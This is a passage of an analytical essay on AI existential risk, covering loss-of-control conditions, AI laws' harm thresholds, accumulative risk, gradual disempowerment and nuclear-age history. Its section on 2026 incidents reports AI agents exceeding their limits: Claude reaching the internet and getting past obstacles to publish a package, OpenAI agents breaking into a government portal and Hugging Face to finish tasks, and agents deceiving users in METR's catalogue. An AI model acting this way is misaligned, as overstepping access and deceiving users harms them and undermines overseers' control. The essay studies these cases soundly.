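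- Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control.
- Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI, and cover effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own informed choices.

Each group mixes harms of very different sizes. Malfunctions, for example, include both a chatbot that gives misleading advice and AI systems that nobody can ever shut down. Even the loss-of-control category is wider than existential risk, because it includes cases in which people could regain control, but only by accepting extreme losses.

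The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition leaves these to other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, and concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of what AI can do, so a scandal like the Dutch one is mostly outside its scope. Bengio and colleagues chose this focus because they say policymakers most need help where the science is least developed. In contrast, *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), published in *Science*, addresses both kinds of harm, listing large-scale social harms alongside an irreversible loss of human control.

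Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is uneven. Real cases now provide robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, but for risks that depend on future systems, researchers have to use models, laboratory experiments and theory. Experts disagree sharply about loss of control. Some think it could plausibly end in human extinction, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Governments face what the survey calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may choose useless or harmful measures, and if they wait for proof, they may be too late. Sectoral harms create the same dilemma, but a government that waits too long to regulate hiring software can still regulate it afterwards.

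### What the 2026 incidents can show

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a loss of control. AI systems would need sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. These conditions are useful for interpreting the incidents, which provide more evidence about some conditions than others.

These incidents are most informative about how AI systems get the opportunity to cause harm. A wrong setting gave Claude access to the whole internet, and OpenAI's agent got in through a weak public portal. Both resulted from ordinary carelessness, which will certainly happen again, and neither required a superintelligence.

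The survey, which used evidence published before December 2025, described agents that lost track of long tasks and could not operate for sustained periods. The incidents made that part of the survey out of date. Each of Anthropic's runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and in one of them the model got past a series of obstacles to publish its package. Evading everyone who might try to shut a system down would be much harder, and none of the agents had to do so because nobody was trying to shut them down.

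Propensity is the hardest to judge. The incidents show that AI systems can do harmful things without being told to. OpenAI's agent had a harmless research task and broke in to finish it, a pattern that the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. But nobody noticed for almost eight weeks, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had used that time to keep its access. An agent seeking power for its own sake would probably have behaved differently.

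Experts drew the same distinction after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that people worry about a model that pretends to pursue one goal while pursuing another, and that this incident showed no sign of it. However, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agents both went beyond the task and used some deception. Deceiving a user about one piece of work falls well short of hiding a plan for months, but it uses some of the same abilities.

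A list of survivable incidents does not measure existential risk. Suppose every incident like METR's 44 had the same independent chance of becoming a catastrophe. If that chance were 6.6%, there would still be a 5% probability that none of the 44 would become one, since 0.934⁴⁴ is about 0.05. The absence of a catastrophe therefore rules out only chances above roughly 7% per incident, and only for systems as weak as these. Past incidents are even less informative about extinction, because any record people can consult will contain no extinctions, however great the danger has been.

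Neither of Anthropic's figures measures how often Claude misbehaves when it gets the chance. Anthropic scanned about 481 million records and found four incidents of this severity, or one for every 120 million records, but in most of those records the model probably had no route to the internet. The 80% rate comes from a simulation that Anthropic built to reproduce the incident.

The incidents are better evidence about particular claims. They weaken the claim that developers would quickly notice if an agent broke into a government system, and the claim that any highly capable agent with internet access would start gathering power at once.

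### Where the law draws its lines

Sectoral harms mostly fall under laws that predate modern AI, such as those on discrimination, medical devices, lending and data protection. The European Union's AI Act adds a list of "high-risk" uses, including hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, policing and decisions about public benefits. Because the list is based on use, fairly simple software can qualify, and a system like the Dutch one probably would. Organisations that supply or use such systems have duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

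The same Act treats the most capable general-purpose models separately, as models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Bengio and colleagues warn that their survey uses "systemic risk" for risks from the widespread use of AI, while the Act uses it for "risks of large-scale harm" from the models themselves. The Act sets no threshold, in deaths or money, for large-scale harm.

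California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, and later amendments brought it into line with California's.

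| Law | What it applies to | Threshold of harm | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | AI in listed areas such as benefits, hiring and policing | No figure; concerns health, safety and fundamental rights | Main duties for the listed uses postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | General-purpose models, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | No figure; "large-scale harm" | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
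| California SB 53 | Frontier models, above 10²⁶ training operations | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier models, as in California | The same as California's, after amendment | Takes effect in January 2027 |

These thresholds are far below an existential catastrophe. A bad coach crash can kill 50 people, which is one in every 160 million of the world's population, and $1 billion is less than a hundred-thousandth of the world's annual output. "Catastrophic" in these statutes means something much smaller than the global catastrophes that researchers describe when they write about pandemics or nuclear war.

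The low figures make sense for a law because they set a minimum. A risk of extinction would also qualify, and a company that takes precautions against killing 50 people may prevent some larger disasters too. The weakness of SB 53 is that it caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, whether the company neglected a danger to 51 people or to everyone.

The thresholds also don't sort harms by size alone. Compensation in the Dutch scandal has passed $1 billion, but the scandal would not count under SB 53, because the tax office was not using a frontier model and the losses built up over many years instead of in one incident. The Medicare breach involved the type of company that SB 53 regulates, but it fell far short of both figures. In effect, the law distinguishes between kinds of technology. This is easier to enforce than a distinction between recoverable and unrecoverable harm, because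 nobody can clearly tell the two apart in advance.

### Tools that need survivors

People have good tools for dealing with sectoral AI harms. Most of these tools are used after the damage is done, and they depend on survivors who can act and similar cases to learn from.

In a recall, a manufacturer takes back a product or switches it off. An AI company can likewise shut down a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download, because it has no way to retrieve the copies. If AI systems had escaped human control altogether, a recall would be impossible by definition.

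Lawsuits compensate victims and give companies a reason to be careful, but a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of killing all 8 billion people. At the $7 million per life that Shulman and Thornley use, the expected damage is $560 trillion (1% of $56,000 trillion), while the firm's expected loss in court is at most $10 billion (1% of $1 trillion). In fact it would lose nothing in court, because no one would be left to sue or to hear the case. Its owners would still have a reason to be careful, because they would die too, but that reason would not come from the law. If the catastrophe were instead a permanent dictatorship, the victims would be alive, but the regime would control the courts.

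Liability is hard to assign even for small incidents when an agent acts alone. Bengio and colleagues point out that it may be difficult to tell when and how a failure happened, particularly if several agents were involved.

Insurance can cover sectoral AI harms that occur as many separate losses, but it can't cover an existential catastrophe. If 100,000 clinics each have an independent 1% chance per year of a $500,000 claim because a medical chatbot gave bad advice, an insurer can expect about 1,000 claims a year, and usually between 940 and 1,060. It can nearly always cover them by charging each clinic a little over $5,000 a year. An existential catastrophe would produce no claims until it happened. Then everyone would suffer a total loss at once, with nobody outside the pool to pay for it.

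Incident records come closest to being useful for both kinds of harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how aviation, healthcare and heavy industry collect reports on accidents and near misses, then look for root causes and patterns across cases. Near misses matter most here because researchers can learn from them before a disaster occurs, but they are also easy to misclassify. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) is an entry in a monitor that distinguishes incidents, which have done harm, from hazards, which plausibly could. The machine-written entry mentions breaches at Hugging Face and Modal but says no direct harm has occurred. Researchers studying loss of control need to know when an agent escapes its test environment, but they would miss this case if they counted only events that did harm.

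For existential risk, then, the useful rules are those that apply before anyone has been hurt. Under Australia's proposals after the Medicare breach, for example, a new regulator could penalise AI companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The government's review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. That offence might make companies more careful, but prosecutors could use it only after the harm had happened, and only if the courts were still working.

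## Whether smaller AI harms could add up to an existential one

Kasirzadeh asks whether harms such as discriminatory benefits systems, leaked databases and fake news videos, none of which could end civilisation alone, could do so together if enough of them built up over many years. On the decisive hypothesis, AI causes an existential catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence taking over. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover, and the chance of this happening is called accumulative risk.

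Kasirzadeh argues against Ord, who reserves the word "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event", not a series of events that do great harm only in combination. For Ord, an existential catastrophe must be the moment at which humanity failed. But Kasirzadeh notes that Ord also describes climate change as a gradual process in which small effects from everyone's choices add up. She thinks AI could be dangerous in the same way.

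The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Kasirzadeh's hypothesis also ends with a trigger, which Ord could call the decisive event. The disagreement matters more when there is no trigger. Suppose humanity suffers twenty setbacks, and each removes 10% of the future's remaining expected value. Together they remove about 88% of the original value (1 − 0.9²⁰), but no single setback comes near the 50% or 90% loss that Greaves suggests as a threshold. Someone looking for one decisive event would never find a catastrophe. Greaves's test gives a more sensible answer if we apply it to the whole series.

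### How separate harms could interact

Kasirzadeh relies on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a connected whole affect each other. A disturbance begins in one place, spreads through connections, grows as other parts react to it, and may push the whole system into a different state. For example, one AI model might make an error that other systems build on. Political reactions can also amplify a disturbance. If a government increases surveillance and citizens resist, the government may respond with still more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions.

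Harms that interact can be much worse than the sum of their separate effects. For example, a power grid might have three safeguards that fail independently, and black out only if all three fail at once. If each safeguard fails one time in ten, a blackout happens one time in a thousand. If staff cuts and unreliable software make each safeguard fail half the time, a blackout happens one time in eight. A fivefold increase in each safeguard's failure rate therefore makes a blackout 125 times as likely.

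A threshold can arise when failures cause further failures. Suppose each failure causes R more on average. If R is 0.5, one initial failure leads to an average of two in total, because 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If R is 0.9, the total is 10, and if R is 0.99, it is 100. Once R reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and failures may continue until nothing is left to fail. R could rise toward 1 for years while a society survived every shock.

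The stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 is a small real example. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), trading programs reacted to each other in a spiral that caused a trillion-dollar drop within minutes, before people intervened and restored stability. The crash is good evidence that automated systems can set off cascades, but the market also recovered quickly.

### A perfect storm in 2040

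Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a scenario called "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

In one scenario, AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible by 2040. Criminals break into smart fridges and mirrors, and use networks of hijacked devices to attack power grids. Both democracies and dictatorships watch their citizens constantly, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. A universal basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes needed to pay for it. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-centred blocs.

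Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left the public too divided to help restore order. Hospitals and communication networks fail, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Each step is plausible enough, but the scenario doesn't support the hypothesis very well. Kasirzadeh says a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but an attack that blacks out parts of three continents is not modest. Some of the earlier harms aren't small either, since private laboratories in the scenario use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. A better test would start with something countries regularly survive, such as a banking crisis, and explain why they could not survive this one.

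### Gradual disempowerment

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that needs no cyberattack or AI takeover. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create things and pass them on. If AI can do all of this more cheaply, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people lose much of their ability to influence institutions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the result could be permanent even if AI improves gradually.

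Several feedback loops could drive the process:

- **Economy and state.** As AI earns more of a country's income, the government depends more on AI companies and less on workers. It then has more reason to pass laws that favour those companies, which speeds up automation.
- **Culture and state.** As AI produces more of what people read and watch, it may persuade them that relying on AI is normal. Voters then object less when governments hand over more decisions.
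- **Competition.** A company or country that keeps people in charge may lose to a rival that doesn't, so even leaders who dislike the trend feel pressure to follow it.

The first loop could begin while people are getting richer. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) presents an economic model of the European Union in which automation raises output and wages but lowers labour's share of income. Government deficits then grow, because European countries generally tax labour more heavily than capital.

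Suppose a country has an income of 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital receive 40. The government taxes labour at 40% and capital at 20%, so it collects 24 + 8 = 32, all of which it spends on public services. Automation then raises national income to 150, with 67.5 going to workers and 82.5 to owners. Workers are better off, and the government now collects 27 + 16.5 = 43.5. But workers' share of tax revenue has fallen from 75% to 62%. If public services grow in line with national income, they now cost 48, which leaves a deficit of 4.5. The government could close the gap by taxing capital more, but it would rely even less on workers for revenue.

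*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a future AI economy to states that depend on oil revenue, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where oil has paid for extensive public services. The comparison is still useful, because a government that doesn't need its people's taxes may treat them well while giving them little power to insist on good treatment. The paper proposes taxing AI use before governments lose their incentive to help citizens. Such a tax could pay for services, but it would also make governments more dependent on AI for revenue.

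*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a possible future in which people still vote, but their representatives only approve what algorithms recommend. Governments in this scenario rush to rescue whichever sector is visibly collapsing, so they never deal with the slow loss of human influence.

The philosopher Adam Bales, cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get what they want, and in disenfranchisement, they play the main role in deciding humanity's future. Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe incapacitation and disenfranchisement, so the outcome they fear could happen even if AI systems were obedient.

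### Why would nobody recover?

When past civilisations collapsed, people elsewhere carried on. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread worldwide, but not why survivors would be unable to rebuild, and most of the economies and supply chains that COVID-19 disrupted did recover.

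Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the permanence of a catastrophe has to be shown separately from its severity. People live in such varied places and conditions that some could probably adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. To recover, they would need only enough capacity for a viable future, even if today's institutions and technology never returned. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption therefore supports only the early part of an argument for existential risk.

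One possible reason for permanence is that people could forget how to do things for themselves. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model this with two quantities that run from 0 to 1: human capability, H, and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, D. Capability changes at the rate

α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning, which depends on practice and so shrinks as people delegate more. Learning is also slow when people have little skill to build on. The second part is forgetting, which grows with delegation. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting, and ε (0.01) lets people relearn slowly even when they have no skill left. People delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others delegate too.

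In simulations by Park and colleagues, human capability fell sharply once AI capability reached about 0.85, on a scale where 1 is expert human performance. With AI at 0.80 or below, people kept more than 80% of their capability. At 0.90 they kept 16%, and at 0.95 less than 5%. In the model, requiring people to do a fifth of tasks without AI preserved much more of their skill.

There is evidence that people lose skills this way. Park and colleagues cite a study in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower than other students on exams without it. In another, experienced doctors used AI for twelve weeks to help find precancerous growths in the colon. When they worked without it again, their detection rate had fallen by about a fifth. But students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers showed no decline, so the damage depends on how people use the tool.

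The claim that the loss would be nearly irreversible is much weaker. Park and colleagues estimate that recovery would take about 1/(αε), or 100/α. That would be correct if learning stayed as slow as it is at first, but in their equation it speeds up as skill returns. Solving the equation shows that if people started doing everything themselves again, they would regain half their full capability in about 4.6/α. If 1/α is ten years, that is 46 years instead of a thousand.

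*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) contains another model with a point of no return. If capability falls below a minimum, skills decline to a low level even though a high level is still possible. Simple assumptions about practice can produce a threshold in these models, but the models don't establish where one would lie for a whole society or rule out deliberate retraining by people who fall below it.

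The case that gradual disempowerment would be permanent is stronger, because AI-run institutions would still be working and could resist reform. This lock-in would not require a dictator, since people might remember how to govern themselves but be unable to use strikes, taxes or armies to demand self-government.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts treat society as a passive onlooker. They include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that restrains it, such as protests, strikes and new laws. Disruptive technology has often provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811–1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. The workers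 AI threatens today are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions, so AI may spread through them at different speeds and with different effects. He suggests that fear of advanced AI could transform politics before the technology arrives, an event he calls a "social singularity".

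This is a strong objection to any forecast of a smooth decline, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that governments may suppress an uprising and become stronger. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to suppress uprisings. Differences between countries would help only if the more cautious ones could withstand competition from the rest. Jedlička also somewhat overstates the case against Kasirzadeh, who does discuss society's ability to correct itself but assumes that it weakens as harms build up.

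Other critics think people could respond to problems as they appear, perhaps with help from AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is aligned, since people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. The essay offers a personal guess that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misalignment or from extreme concentration of power. But *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* treats leaving the problem to future AI as one of several ways researchers avoid thinking about it.

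A lot depends on whose instructions AI systems follow. In a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one commenter wondered whether giving everyone an AI representative that faithfully served their interests would be enough. The representative could warn its user that people were losing influence. But most powerful AI systems might work for companies and governments, and a citizen's representative could do little if those organisations no longer had to listen to citizens.

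### What would count as crossing the threshold?

Kasirzadeh does not say how much damage would make society fragile enough to collapse. She suggests researchers look for the threshold using risk assessments, historical precedents, expert opinion and continuous monitoring. She answers the objection that the accumulative process is too complex to predict by arguing that facing this complexity is an advantage, because it helps people monitor the right things.

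Monitoring would be useful, but without a threshold it is hard to see what could count against the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh draws the path to collapse as a zigzag, in which society partly recovers from some shocks but becomes more fragile overall. A supporter could therefore interpret any recovery as temporary. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to choose a measure of fragility in advance, such as how long hospitals take to restore services after a cyberattack, and predict that it will worsen as AI spreads.

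Gradual disempowerment has the same problem. Kulveit and colleagues list finding tipping points among their research priorities. More than a year later, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still called for a formal framework to define the idea, even for military systems alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, says that deferring to an AI is not necessarily disempowering or even a problem.

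Sienicki and Sienicki offer a better starting point by arguing that delegation alone is not disempowerment if people keep effective decision rights, can replace the AI, and have institutions able to change the arrangement. Suppose a country lets AI run its benefits system. If parliament can end the contract and officials can still calculate payments, people have only delegated the work. But if nobody understands the rules and every attempt at reform depends on the same AI, people may have lost control of the system. Governments could test whether they still have control by occasionally running the system without AI.

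The term "existential risk" also becomes less useful if it covers every harm that weakens trust or institutions, because it then no longer separates a data breach from the end of civilisation. Kasirzadeh partly avoids this problem by limiting the hypothesis to "critically significant" harms and accepting that not all social risks have existential implications. But it is hard to tell which harms are critical without knowing where the threshold is.

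### AI as an amplifier of other dangers

Some AI harms may be more clearly described as existential risk factors, meaning that they make an existential catastrophe from another source more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that current and near-term AI could be such a factor without becoming superintelligent.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a world war this century, and a 2% chance that such a war would permanently destroy civilisation. The existential risk from war is then 0.2%. If AI-generated disinformation raises the chance of war to 15%, the existential risk rises to 0.3%, even though disinformation could never destroy civilisation by itself. Many harms are not risk factors in this sense, because they leave the chance of every existential catastrophe unchanged.

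Angela Kellett defends a similar view in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), after an 18-month project on how AI affects nuclear weapons, biology, cybersecurity and military decisions. She concludes that AI changes the "speed, scale, complexity, and interaction" of existing risks rather than simply adding a new one. Governments could therefore draw on the experts, treaties and agencies that already deal with those risks. But the view that AI amplifies existing risks doesn't rule out a separate danger from misaligned superintelligence, which precautions against war or pandemics might do little to prevent.

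### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

If small harms can contribute to an existential catastrophe, then reducing them also reduces existential risk. Kasirzadeh hopes that this will help to unite people focused on current harms with people focused on existential risk, who often compete for attention. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and called for serious discussion of "actual risks" and action to contain them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that people can care about both kinds of risk, and about the connections between them.

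Critics argue that extinction is speculative, while biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation are already hurting people. Some add that talk of all-powerful future AI benefits technology companies because it draws attention away from what their products do now. Others object to whose fears get priority, and *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes the charge that wealthy parties in the global North are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks and child abuse material, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

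One version of this argument makes the doubtful claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract people from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success attracted investors and the rapid development that followed made people more worried about extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk change what the public worries about. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes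 and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how ratings changed among people who read about existential risk, compared with the control group.

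| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*Not statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple tests.

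The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. Even if none of them were true, about three would pass an uncorrected 5% test by chance. The best evidence for distraction is from the May experiment, where the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42. That fall narrowly missed significance after correction, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. In the June experiment, participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

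In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude from message tests with 1,063 people that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health make the public more worried about AI than messages about extinction do. Warnings about extinction may therefore influence the public less than either their supporters or critics assume.

However, Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, not the effect of years of news coverage. Participants could also give every danger a high rating, whereas a parliamentary committee has to divide its hearing days, and a foundation its money, between risks such as extinction and discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise, regulation and the political agenda. The review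 also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

Recent policy partly supports the critics. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* left bias and privacy to other bodies, and the European Union postponed its main requirements for AI used in hiring, policing and benefits but not its rules for the most capable models. These decisions alone don't show that fear of extinction caused the delay. To find out, researchers would need to study how lawmakers and funders made their decisions, which public surveys don't measure.

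## How nuclear war became the standard comparison

People who warn that AI could end humanity take much of their language from the nuclear age. The idea of human extinction is older than the bomb. Moynihan, in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, dates it to the last few centuries. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, cite Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) as an early example, in which the narrator sees everyone else die, mostly from a plague. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb were in a new position, because they briefly thought they might cause human extinction themselves.

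### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In July 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss nuclear weapons. They included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote a summary of the meeting. Teller already wanted to build a second kind of bomb, which would use the heat of an atomic explosion to fuse nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and release far more energy. He asked whether the same heat might start fusion in the air.

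Air is mostly nitrogen. When two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough, they can turn into oxygen and carbon and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to repeat the process, the fire would spread around the world. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, prints a 1991 interview in which Bethe tells the story. Oppenheimer called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell Arthur Compton, his superior. Bethe meanwhile did a calculation, found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", and soon persuaded Teller and Oppenheimer. (Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* puts Oppenheimer's trip in July 1943, but Bethe's date of 1942 fits the Berkeley meeting better.)

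A fire spreads only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. Fusion in air would produce fast-moving particles, which would pass much of their energy to electrons. The electrons would radiate it away, and because air is transparent, the radiation would escape instead of keeping the region hot. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin made this argument in a 1946 report, choosing the most dangerous assumption wherever the physics was uncertain. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that losses to radiation "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions". They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental data behind it. The report came out a year after the first bomb test, but Bethe insisted that the physicists had settled the question before the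 test.

Bethe (1946) gave the public a simpler explanation of why a bomb would not ignite the air or sea, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by veterans of the bomb project. A bomb heats the air or water around it to roughly a million degrees, but the centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million. Even at that temperature, hydrogen fuses so slowly that a star's supply lasts for billions of years. Fusion continues in a star because the heat can hardly escape, while a small pocket of hot water would lose its heat almost at once. Bethe added that physicists would have to repeat the check before testing any improved bomb.

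### Three in a million

On 16 July 1945, before the first nuclear test, the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. The public knew about the worry within months. Bethe's 1946 article begins by mentioning "much public discussion" of it, and Time magazine reported that he had reassured a Senate committee.

The most famous version is from a 1959 Sunday newspaper supplement, in which the novelist Pearl S. Buck described a conversation with Compton. In her account, Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". He would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in one million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, so the project continued.

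Whether that limit is strict depends on whether future lives are counted. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all is an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. Using Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, the expected loss is 30 billion.

There are good reasons to doubt that anyone applied such a limit. When a radiation physicist repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. He also told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations, which would explain why Compton was still worried years later. The 1946 report gives a safety margin, meaning the ratio of losses to gains, rather than a probability. Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, since many of Compton's quotes in it repeat his 1956 memoir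 almost word for word. The number has also changed in retelling, as Horgan gives it as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure.

Bethe also misremembered the date of Compton's interview, placing it about ten years too early. But the physics doesn't depend on his memory, and later calculations at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory supported his conclusion. Most likely, a few scientists were seriously alarmed for a short time, did the calculation and stopped worrying. They could do this because they had a well-tested theory of how nuclei collide, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of what a superintelligence would do.

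### From ruined cities to extinction

After the destruction of Hiroshima in August 1945, many writers used apocalyptic language, but hardly any meant extinction. Torres (2023), in *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands*, cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who wrote that month that "either we shall all perish" or people would have to acquire some common sense, but then described the worst case as a return to small farming communities, as in the Dark Ages.

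Torres dates the change to 1 March 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Physicists expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it was about 15. Radioactive coral fell on roughly 7,000 square miles of ocean and on a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator later died. Scientists detected traces of the fallout as far away as Europe, so people who lived nowhere near a target now had reason to be afraid. The test also showed that weapons physicists could make large mistakes, even though they had been right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

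That December, Russell warned of "universal death" in a BBC broadcast to six or seven million people. He then turned the broadcast into a joint statement and asked Albert Einstein to sign it. Russell received Einstein's letter of agreement just after hearing that Einstein had died. He released the statement in London on 9 July 1955. All but two of its eleven signatories were Nobel laureates, according to McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement*.

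*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Pugwash, 1955) calls the loss of London, New York and Moscow "one of the minor disasters" of a war with hydrogen bombs, because the world might recover from it within a few centuries but might not recover from fallout that spread everywhere. The manifesto thus drew the distinction between a global catastrophe and an existential one decades before philosophers defined the terms. The signatories were also more careful about probability than Russell had been on the radio, where he said such a war was "quite likely" to end the human race. The manifesto says it "might quite possibly" do so. The signatories wrote that no expert called the worst outcome certain, but that nobody could rule it out and "the men who know most are the most gloomy".

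They proposed abolishing war. They thought a ban on nuclear weapons would be useful only as a first step, since both sides would start making bombs again as soon as war broke out. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 and kept scientists from both sides of the Cold War talking to each other. Beard and Bronson credit the conferences with laying groundwork for several arms treaties. Meanwhile, the *Bulletin* had put a "Doomsday Clock" on its cover, with midnight representing catastrophe. Its editors set the clock at two minutes to midnight in 1953 and moved it back to seventeen minutes in 1991, after the Cold War ended.

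### Schell, Bostrom and the first man-made existential risk

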